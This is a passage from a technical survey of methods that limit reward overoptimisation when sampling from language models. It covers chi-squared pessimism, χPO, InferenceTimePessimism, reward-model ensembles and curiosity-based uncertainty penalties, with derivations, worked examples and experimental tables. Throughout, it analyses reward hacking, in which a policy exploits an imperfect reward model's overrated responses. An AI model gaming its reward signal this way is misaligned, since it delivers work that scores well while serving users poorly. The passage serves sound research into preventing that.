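$$r(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\geq\; r(a^*) - 2\,b(a^*).$$

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the *best* arm. This bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the other arms, and it depends on how many there are only through the logarithm in $b$. Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for problems with many steps.

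Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best arm accounts for at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of $n$ records, the expected loss of a pessimistic choice is at most about $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, ignoring a logarithm. No method can improve on that rate in general when $C^* \geq 2$. This $C^*$ is the bandit version of the coverage coefficient. Pessimism isn't always the best use of the data, because when $C^*$ is below 2, the best arm appears in more than half the records, and choosing the most common arm has an expected loss that falls exponentially with $n$. No single setting of the penalty is optimal in both situations.

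### Why the chi-squared divergence?

Long responses rarely repeat, so it is not useful to count how often a particular one appears in a reward model's training data. Huang and colleagues use the reference model's distribution instead of counts. The question is then how much of the reward model's average accuracy under that distribution remains when a policy favours different responses.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit used in earlier sections, by separating the weight that a policy $\pi$ puts on each response from the size of the error there, $\Delta(y) = |\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|$:

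$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\Delta(y) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\Delta(y)^2} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence in another form:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right] = \frac12\,(C^\pi - 1).$$

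A limit on this divergence is therefore a limit on how much error the policy can exploit. The KL divergence gives no comparable limit. For example, a policy might return one overrated response half the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. If the reference model gives that response a probability of one in 10,000, the KL divergence is 3.9 nats and the coverage coefficient is about 2,500. If the probability is one in 100 million, the KL divergence rises only to 8.5 nats, while the coverage coefficient rises to about 25 million. Overrating the response by one point adds $10^{-4}$ to the mean squared error in the first case and $10^{-8}$ in the second, yet the policy overstates its reward by 0.5 in both. The bound also gives 0.5 in both cases, because the product of the coverage coefficient and the squared error is the same.

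Subtracting the bound from the average proxy reward gives a floor under the true reward:

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

In the worked example, where $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the floor is 0.28 for a single draw, 0.505 for best-of-16 and 0.06 for best-of-256. The last figure is what best-of-256 gets when D is worthless. A pessimist would choose the policy with the highest floor, 0.51. Best-of-16 comes close, so best-of-$N$ can already be fairly pessimistic if $N$ is chosen well.

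Huang and colleagues use a closely related objective that is easier to optimise, because it subtracts the divergence without a square root:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the resulting policy, the two objectives have the same solution.

### χPO, the training-time precursor

The penalty came to test-time alignment from fine-tuning. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built it into a training algorithm called χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation). χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that needs no separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact, derived earlier, that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective satisfies $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. It substitutes this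 expression for the reward in the formula used to train reward models, and adjusts the language model itself until it predicts which responses people preferred.

χPO replaces $\log z$ in that expression with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The added $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation fails there. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ comparisons, the regret against a good policy shrinks like $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$. The constants can be large, since one of them grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For DPO, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if they cover the good policy well.

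An example with four responses illustrates the difference. A safe one has probability ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare ones have probability $1/(2n)$ each, and one of these has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The remaining response is worthless. About one time in seven, the $n$ comparisons used to fit the reward model include neither rare response, and the model may then rank those two in the wrong order.

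Suppose this has happened with $n = 10{,}000$. At $\beta = 0.054$, the exponential rule, which DPO approximates, returns the wrong rare response about half the time. A larger $\beta$ makes it return that response less often but the common worthless one more often. The best compromise is $\beta \approx 0.11$, where the regret against the safe response is 0.01. A pure chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.25$ reduces the regret to 0.0001, so the KL penalty does much worse here, though its regret is still small. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

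The experiment compared χPO with DPO by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model on the Reddit summarisation data and having GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. In the standard setup of one pass through the data at $\beta = 0.05$, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes at the same $\beta$, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. The benefit of χPO was mostly robustness to settings that let the model drift too far from its starting point.

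### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Huang and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty at answering time, with no training. Finding the policy that maximises the penalised objective takes one observation. Moving a little probability onto response $y$ earns $\hat r(y)$ per unit of probability, and raises the penalty by $\beta\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ per unit. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be equal for all the responses the policy uses, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would improve the objective. Calling this common value $\lambda$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the target distribution:

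$$\pi_\beta^\chi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is also a cut-off: the policy never returns a response that scores below it. Above the cut-off, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as under the exponential rule. No response can become more than about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it was, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Under the exponential rule, this limit is on the order of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

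The algorithm approximates this target in three steps.

1. It draws $N$ responses from the reference model and scores them.
2. It finds the $\lambda$ for which the multiplier averages exactly 1 over those samples, so that the probabilities sum to about 1.
3. It runs rejection sampling on $N$ further draws. It accepts each response with probability $(\hat r(y) - \lambda)/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$, or zero if the score is below $\lambda$, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference model.

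The second step needs only a sorted list of scores. Suppose that 100 samples contain 50 copies of A, 40 of B, 9 of C and one of D, and let $\beta = 0.03$. If all the samples were above the cut-off, $\lambda$ would be the average score minus $\beta$, or $0.382 - 0.03 = 0.352$. But A scores only 0.2, so it is below the cut-off. Without A, the equation gives $(0.282 - 0.03)/0.5 = 0.504$, which is just above B's score of 0.5, so B is below the cut-off too. Without A and B, it gives $(0.082 - 0.03)/0.1 = 0.52$. This is between B's score and C's score of 0.8, so $\lambda = 0.52$.

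The third step then never accepts A or B, accepts C with probability $0.28/0.48 = 0.58$ and always accepts D. Overall it accepts one draw in 16. A budget of 16 draws would run out without an acceptance 36% of the time, and a budget of 64 draws only 1.6% of the time. The algorithm uses only samples and scores, so it also works through an interface that doesn't reveal the reference model's probabilities.

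Huang and colleagues derive the formula $\beta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C^{\pi^*}}$ for the best guarantee, which gives $\beta = 0.03$ when $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$ and $C^{\pi^*} = 11.1$. The table compares this with other values of $\beta$, assuming the algorithm has enough samples to match its target. The last column again shows the case where D really is excellent and C is worth 0.467.

| β | λ | A | B | C | D | Average draws | True reward | True reward if D is excellent |
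|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 16 | 0.672 | 0.552 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.544 | 0.392 | 0.064 | 6.4 | 0.586 | 0.519 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.197 | 0.557 | 0.215 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 0.490 | 0.449 |

At $\beta = 0.03$, this method's true reward is 0.672, close to its maximum here of 0.675 at $\beta = 0.032$. Best-of-N reaches at most 0.626, and the exponential rule about 0.53. Much of the gain over the exponential rule comes from the cut-off, which removes A and B completely without needing a multiplier so steep that D dominates the choice.

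But D's multiplier is 16 and C's is only 9.3. The multiplier depends only on the score, so a rare response gets the same multiplier as a common one with the same score, and D isn't treated as suspicious. The method is pessimistic only in that the multiplier grows slowly. If a rule raises the odds of a higher-scoring response at least as much as those of a lower-scoring one, it can't get more than 0.72 in this example, because C is only nine times as common as D to begin with. The cap at 0.8 in the previous section reached that limit only because we placed it exactly at C's score.

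The table also shows that the algorithm's choice depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.002$, the penalty is so weak that the algorithm always returns D. At $\beta = 0.3$, it returns B more often than C.

### The limit for any rule, and a guarantee that matches it

As the first section showed, for every selection rule there is a problem on which its regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$. The proof shows why this holds however cautious the rule is. In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score, so it doesn't help the rule choose. The rule then returns responses according to some distribution $\hat\pi$, and the true rewards are chosen after $\hat\pi$ is fixed, within the allowed squared error.

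If $\hat\pi$ is far from the reference model, the proof uses the reference model as the good policy and lowers the true reward of responses that $\hat\pi$ overweights. If $\hat\pi$ is close to the reference model, the good policy is instead a mixture of the reference model and the policy it covers worst, and the proof raises the true reward of responses that $\hat\pi$ underweights. Both cases give a loss of the stated size. The construction is slightly more permissive than the rest of the theory because it allows negative true rewards.

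InferenceTimePessimism matches this limit up to a constant factor. For the target distribution itself, the argument starts from the same three-part split of regret that Huang and colleagues use for best-of-N. The target maximises the penalised objective, so its proxy reward falls short of the good policy's by at most the difference in their penalties:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\beta^\chi) \;\leq\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\left(C^{\pi^*} - C^{\pi_\beta^\chi}\right) \;+\; \sqrt{C^{\pi_\beta^\chi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

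The last term is the reward model's possible overrating of the responses actually returned. For best-of-N, the bound on this term grows with $N$. Here the penalty offsets it, because $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} - \beta C/2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ for every value of $C$. This leaves

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\beta^\chi) \;\leq\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta\, C^{\pi^*}}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

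The middle term accounts for regret from too much caution and the last for regret from too little. They are equal at $\beta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C^{\pi^*}}$, where the bound totals $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$. Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues extends this to the actual algorithm, with larger constants to cover the errors from estimating $\lambda$ and stopping after $N$ draws. In the worked example, the actual regret is 0.128, while even the bound for the ideal target is 0.67. As with best-of-N, the theory is more useful for predicting how regret scales than how large it is.

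The theorem requires $N$ to be at least a constant times $(R_{\max}/\beta)\log(R_{\max}/(\beta\varepsilon))$. With the best $\beta$, this is about $R_{\max}\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}/\varepsilon$ samples, ignoring the logarithm. The required number of samples therefore grows as the reward model becomes more accurate, because there is more to gain from using it fully. Huang and colleagues prove that every rule has worst-case regret of at least about $1/N$ for any $N$ up to about $1/\varepsilon$, so this dependence on $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable.

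Best-of-N needs fewer samples to reach its own, weaker guarantee. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and coverage is good, that guarantee is a regret of around 0.01 from about 100 samples. InferenceTimePessimism guarantees around 0.001 from about 1,000. (Both comparisons ignore constants and logarithms.)

### What does scaling-monotone mean?

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm *scaling-monotone* because, for a fixed $\beta$, the same regret bound holds for every sufficiently large $N$, so drawing more samples never makes the guarantee worse. Best-of-N lacks this property because its bound contains the term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, which grows with $N$. With the scaling-monotone algorithm, the operator can set $N$ as high as the computing budget allows and use $\beta$ alone to control how far to trust the reward model, whereas in best-of-N, $N$ determines both.

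The term describes the guarantee, not performance itself. Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote that true reward may still decline with $N$ if the algorithm starts out above its guaranteed level, but that it won't fall below that level. If $\beta$ is badly chosen, the guaranteed level can be too low to be useful. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.002$, the algorithm's true reward with a single sample is roughly 0.37, about the same as the reference model's, and it falls to zero as $N$ grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the regret bound at that $\beta$ is about 2.8, more than any possible regret.

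The best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on the coverage of a good policy, and an operator may know neither. Huang and colleagues respond that best-of-N can't reach the optimal guarantee in general even when both are known. If only the error is known, setting $\beta = \varepsilon$ still limits regret to at most about $C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon$, a good guarantee when coverage is good. In the worked example, this gives $\beta = 0.1$ and a true reward of 0.586. Maximising the floor $\hat J(\pi) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ also requires only the error, and gives $\beta \approx 0.031$ and a true reward of 0.674. But both methods need the error on the prompt at hand, and measuring that requires true rewards.

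### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers: school mathematics problems from GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 512 harder problems from MATH. They used five language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, built from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt and language model, they generated about 20,000 responses, then drew smaller sets from this pool and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

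The implementation departs from the theory in two ways. It uses the same samples to estimate $\lambda$ and to run rejection sampling, and if it accepts none of them, it returns the best-of-N response instead of a draw from the reference model.

The table shows the results for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with a budget of $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ samples. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, so a rise from 50% to 55% correct would count as 10.

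| Task and rule | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.87 | 5.61 | 12.03 | 12.44 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 | 4.10 | 12.12 | 13.12 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.71 | 14.29 | 24.48 | 21.12 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 | 7.57 | 25.41 | 16.20 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.41 | 18.36 | 41.47 | 26.72 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 | 15.36 | 41.74 | 21.72 |

On GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than a single draw, and pessimism prevented this. That difference is well outside the margin of error, since the standard errors are about 1 point, but most of the other differences are not. On MMLU and MATH the standard errors are 4 to 6 points, so the apparent advantages of pessimism there could easily be chance.

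The main comparison covers 44 combinations of task, language model and reward model. Pessimism has the higher average in 28 of them, best-of-N in 15, and one is a tie. Pessimism leads in 20 of the 22 combinations that use the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 that use the two larger ones. Each method sometimes leads by a wide margin. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, pessimism gained 4.15% with OASST while best-of-N lost 12.10%, but with ARMO-RM best-of-N gained 63.69% and pessimism 53.19%.

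The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report the best $\beta$ for each combination but fix $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller $N$ would have helped best-of-N where reward hacking occurs, and they acknowledge that best-of-N with a well-tuned $N$ performs about as well as their algorithm. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism protects against the harm from drawing too many samples with a poor reward model, but not the claim that it beats well-tuned best-of-N.

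In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K with OASST and a tuned $\beta$, accuracy kept rising with $N$ under pessimism but not under best-of-N. Over a range of $\beta$ values, pessimism suffered less from reward hacking than best-of-N did, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning $\beta$. At small values of $\beta$, accuracy dipped slightly for some values of $N$. They attribute this to the algorithm often accepting none of the samples when $N$ is also small, and so falling back to best-of-N.

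Best-of-N faced little risk when ARMO-RM was the reward model. For one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, the highest-scoring wrong answer from Gemma-2-2B scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-N would always choose a correct answer if $N$ were large enough. They note that their algorithm may be too conservative in such cases.

Huang and colleagues attribute the small differences overall to the answers in these tests being simply right or wrong. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, a policy that returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, makes each of them $1/p$ times as likely. The average coverage coefficient and the uniform one are then both $1/p$, and best-of-N with a suitable $N$ already has a nearly optimal guarantee. Huang and colleagues expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when the grading is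 finer, for example when a proof has to be correct as well as its final answer, but they leave that test to future work. Their one experiment without right-or-wrong answers compared responses to 128 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and was too small and noisy to separate the two methods.

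## Can each response be marked down for doubt about its score?

InferenceTimePessimism treats two responses with the same score alike, even if one score rests on plenty of data and the other is an extrapolation. A rule can instead estimate the doubt about each score and subtract it. Such a rule draws $N$ responses, as best-of-N does, and returns the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\, u(y).$$

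The term $u(y)$ estimates how uncertain the score of $y$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the cut-off in the previous section. The difference is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true reward probably exceeds if the penalty is as large as the reward model's likely error. The pessimistic bandit rule has the same form, with a penalty based on counts of records. At $\lambda = 0$ the rule is best-of-N, and at very large $\lambda$ it returns the response with the lowest $u(y)$, regardless of reward.

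In the worked example, suppose the penalties $\lambda u(y)$ are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6 for A to D. The last two columns show what happens if one penalty is wrong.

| Response | Proxy reward | Penalty | Penalised score | If D's penalty is 0.1 | If C's penalty is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mediocre | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, good | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C, excellent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
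| D, overrated | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| True reward for large N | | | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the original penalties, the rule returns C whenever C is among the samples. True reward is 0.734 at $N = 16$, compared with 0.626 for best-of-16, and keeps rising towards 0.8 as $N$ grows. The rules in the previous section could not get past 0.72 because they never favour a lower-scoring response over a higher-scoring one. A penalty can do this by reversing the order of C and D.

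The rule doesn't penalize a response just for being rare. In the version of the example where D has a true reward of 1.0 and C has 0.467, if D's penalty is only 0.1, the rule returns D whenever it is drawn, and true reward approaches 1. InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta = 0.03$ returns C 84% of the time and D 16% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.552.

But if D is worthless and its penalty is 0.1, the four responses keep their original order, so the rule makes the same choice as best-of-N and true reward falls to zero. If C's penalty is 0.5, the rule settles on B, which is worse than best-of-14 with no penalty.

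The penalties don't have to be exact. D's penalised score of 0.4 is still above its true reward of 0, so it is not a valid lower bound, but it is low enough to rank D below C. If we multiply all four penalties by the same factor, C still wins for any factor between 0.4 and 6. Above 6, the rule returns A, because A has no penalty.

The worst-case limit that Huang and colleagues proved still applies, since the true rewards could be unrelated to whatever the penalty measures. The method assumes that when a real reward model makes a mistake, there is some observable sign of it.

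### Ensembles of reward models

One observable sign is disagreement. If we train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, they should agree where the data settle the score and may differ where they extrapolate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of such an ensemble:

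$$\bar r(y) = \frac1k\sum_i r_i(y), \qquad \min_i r_i(y), \qquad \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i \big(r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2.$$

Averaging the reward models' scores is not pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates a response can still give it the highest average. Taking the minimum score, known as the worst-case rule, avoids this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The variance-penalised rule subtracts a measure of the models' disagreement from their average score.

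Suppose that five models all give C a score of 0.8, while four of them give D a score of 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.1. D's average is 0.82, so the average rule still returns D. D's minimum is 0.1, and its variance is 0.13, so its penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.755. Both are below C's 0.8, so both pessimistic rules return C.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human labellers disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five proxy models trained on the same data, differing only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples.

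With proxies of 44 million parameters, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The score didn't fall as $N$ grew under either pessimistic rule, but it did under the plain average when labels were noisy. Four or five models were enough, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. A single model's accuracy on held-out data was a poor predictor of its robustness. The model with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

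But much of the gain came from averaging. With noisy labels and 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues compared the responses each ensemble chose with those the single models chose. The average won 57.8% of these comparisons, the worst-case rule 58.3% and the variance-penalised rule 58.2%, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. For proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the average won 72.3% and the variance-penalised rule 73.8%. Pessimism had its largest advantage over averaging with the smallest proxies, of 7 million parameters, where the variance-penalised rule won 61.3% and the average 57.7%.

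### Why models that share errors fail together

Members of an ensemble can also make the same mistakes, especially if they start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

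The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 57% of the time. With 64 candidates, the summary a model scored highest received an average of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore also share part of their overestimates.

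Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. This doesn't affect which response has the highest average across models, but it can make the minimum meaningless, because the model with the lowest constant may give every response its lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

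The table shows the percentage of times the chosen response beat one from the unaligned model, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data. It covers the largest ensembles, with best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue. Choosing with a single reward model gave 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
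|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Separate pretraining helped in every comparison. Pessimism gave no clear benefit, and the pessimistic rules came out slightly ahead only with smaller models on summaries. When the language model PaLM 2 served as a second judge, ensembles again beat single reward models on both tasks, and separate pretraining had a significant advantage on summaries but not on dialogue.

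When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ones had shared weaknesses. The share of dialogue answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. This is why D's penalty is only 0.1 in the worked example.

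*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for averaging. Suppose each reward model comes from an independent training run, and let $\bar r$ be the average over all possible runs. As the number of models $n$ grows, the true reward from applying the exponential rule to the ensemble's average approaches the true reward from applying it to $\bar r$, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the errors of individual runs average out to zero, $\bar r$ is the true reward. If every run tends to overrate D, so does $\bar r$, and adding more models doesn't help. The theorem is little help in choosing the number of models, because for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the constant in the bound can be as large as 110,000.

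### Recent estimates of uncertainty

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods. To save computation, many newer ensembles share one language model and train only small output networks on top, so they lose the diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The comparison found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies used a single method without comparing it with others, and started from a general language model when one already tuned for reward modelling would have worked better.

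*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested whether various methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty could identify the half of the samples on which the model is most accurate. Ensembles and other existing methods generally did better than random selection, but their performance varied across three preference datasets and across measures of accuracy.

Uncertainty can also be estimated from a single model, without an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses either ten reward models or one model prompted to give a range of scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for a single learned reward and applies them to best-of-N, with 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. For one pair of answers, the interval for the difference in reward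 runs from −1.14 to 1.18. This includes zero, so it is unclear which answer is better. For another pair, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so one answer has a clearly higher reward.

The worst-case rule is also still used. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fine-tunes several language models, derives a reward from each, and takes the lowest. It then draws responses from the resulting policy by rejection sampling, without training a final model.

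### Caution: a penalty from one reward model

Training several reward models is expensive, and many organisations have only one for each domain. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block derive a penalty from a single reward model by measuring how unfamiliar a response is. Their method adapts curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that gives a program a bonus for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly, because bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. They turn this bonus into a penalty, as in offline reinforcement learning.

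The method has three steps:

1. It passes a prompt and a response through the first ten layers of the reward model and reads off the internal features, a list of numbers $T(x,y)$.
2. It trains a smaller or simpler network, the predictor $P(x,y)$, to reproduce these features on typical responses. The language model generates these responses itself, so this step needs no human labels or correct answers.
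3. When choosing among samples, it uses the squared prediction error as the uncertainty, $u(y) = \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$, and returns the response with the highest penalised score.

Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward. The predictor must not become too good, because it should be accurate only on responses like those it saw in training. A predictor with the same structure as the reward model reproduced the features about twice as accurately as simpler ones, but at $N = 512$ the answers chosen with it were correct 78.4% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler predictors.

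Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training questions, then tested it on GSM8K test questions, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. They put rewards and penalties on a common scale and mixed them with a weight $\lambda$, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone.

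The table shows percentage accuracy, first at the best $N$ for each method and then at $N = 512$.

| Rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (best-of-N) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

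On GSM8K at $N = 512$, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5%, but they compare the combined rule at its best $N$ with best-of-N at 512. The relative gain is 13.4% when both use 512 and 4.2%, or 3.3 percentage points, when each uses its best $N$, so the combined rule beat even a well-tuned best-of-N in this test. They describe the combined rule's accuracy as rising steadily with $N$, but in their results it fell 1.5 points from its peak.

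On GSM8K, the decline at large $N$ was smaller with caution than with chi-squared regularisation, soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson. Adding caution's penalty to any of these three methods gave about the same stability as caution alone.

The reward model was weak. Yu and colleagues chose OASST because it did better here than two small Skywork V2 models of comparable size, but results with all three declined at large $N$. With the larger Skywork models that Yano and colleagues tested, results kept improving on average up to 8,192 samples, which leaves less for a penalty to correct.

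### Comparison with random network distillation

The best-known form of curiosity, *random network distillation*, trains the predictor to reproduce the output of a network with random weights. Yu and colleagues tested this as an alternative source of penalties. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ for different mixing weights.

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
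| Reward model's features | 71.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Random network | 71.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

The random network reduced the decline by at most 3.7 points and did not improve on best-of-N's peak accuracy at any weight. Penalizing unfamiliarity therefore helps only when the features represent something relevant to the task. Yu and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of $\lambda$, which is fair between 0.6 and 1, but at 0.2 the penalty prevents very little of the decline.

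### What the theorem proves

Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector $y$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a linear function that depends only on the part of $y$ inside a small subspace $V$. The reward model is also linear and is exactly right inside $V$, but it adds an error that depends on $y_\perp$, the part of $y$ outside $V$:

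$$\hat r(y) = r^*(y) + \langle w, y_\perp \rangle.$$

The proof also treats the two parts of $y$ as independent. This makes the errors normally distributed and independent of quality. Under these conditions, best-of-N keeps improving as $N$ grows but achieves only a fixed fraction of what it would with a perfect reward model. If quality and error have the same spread, that fraction is $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%.

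Now suppose the penalty is $\lambda\|y_\perp\|$, with $\lambda$ at least $\|w\|$. The error is at most $\|w\|\,\|y_\perp\|$, so the penalised score never exceeds the true reward. The chosen response then falls short of the best sample by at most $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|y_\perp\|$ on average, however many samples the rule draws. The true reward of the best sample grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$, so the shortfall goes to zero as a fraction of that reward. The lead over best-of-N also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

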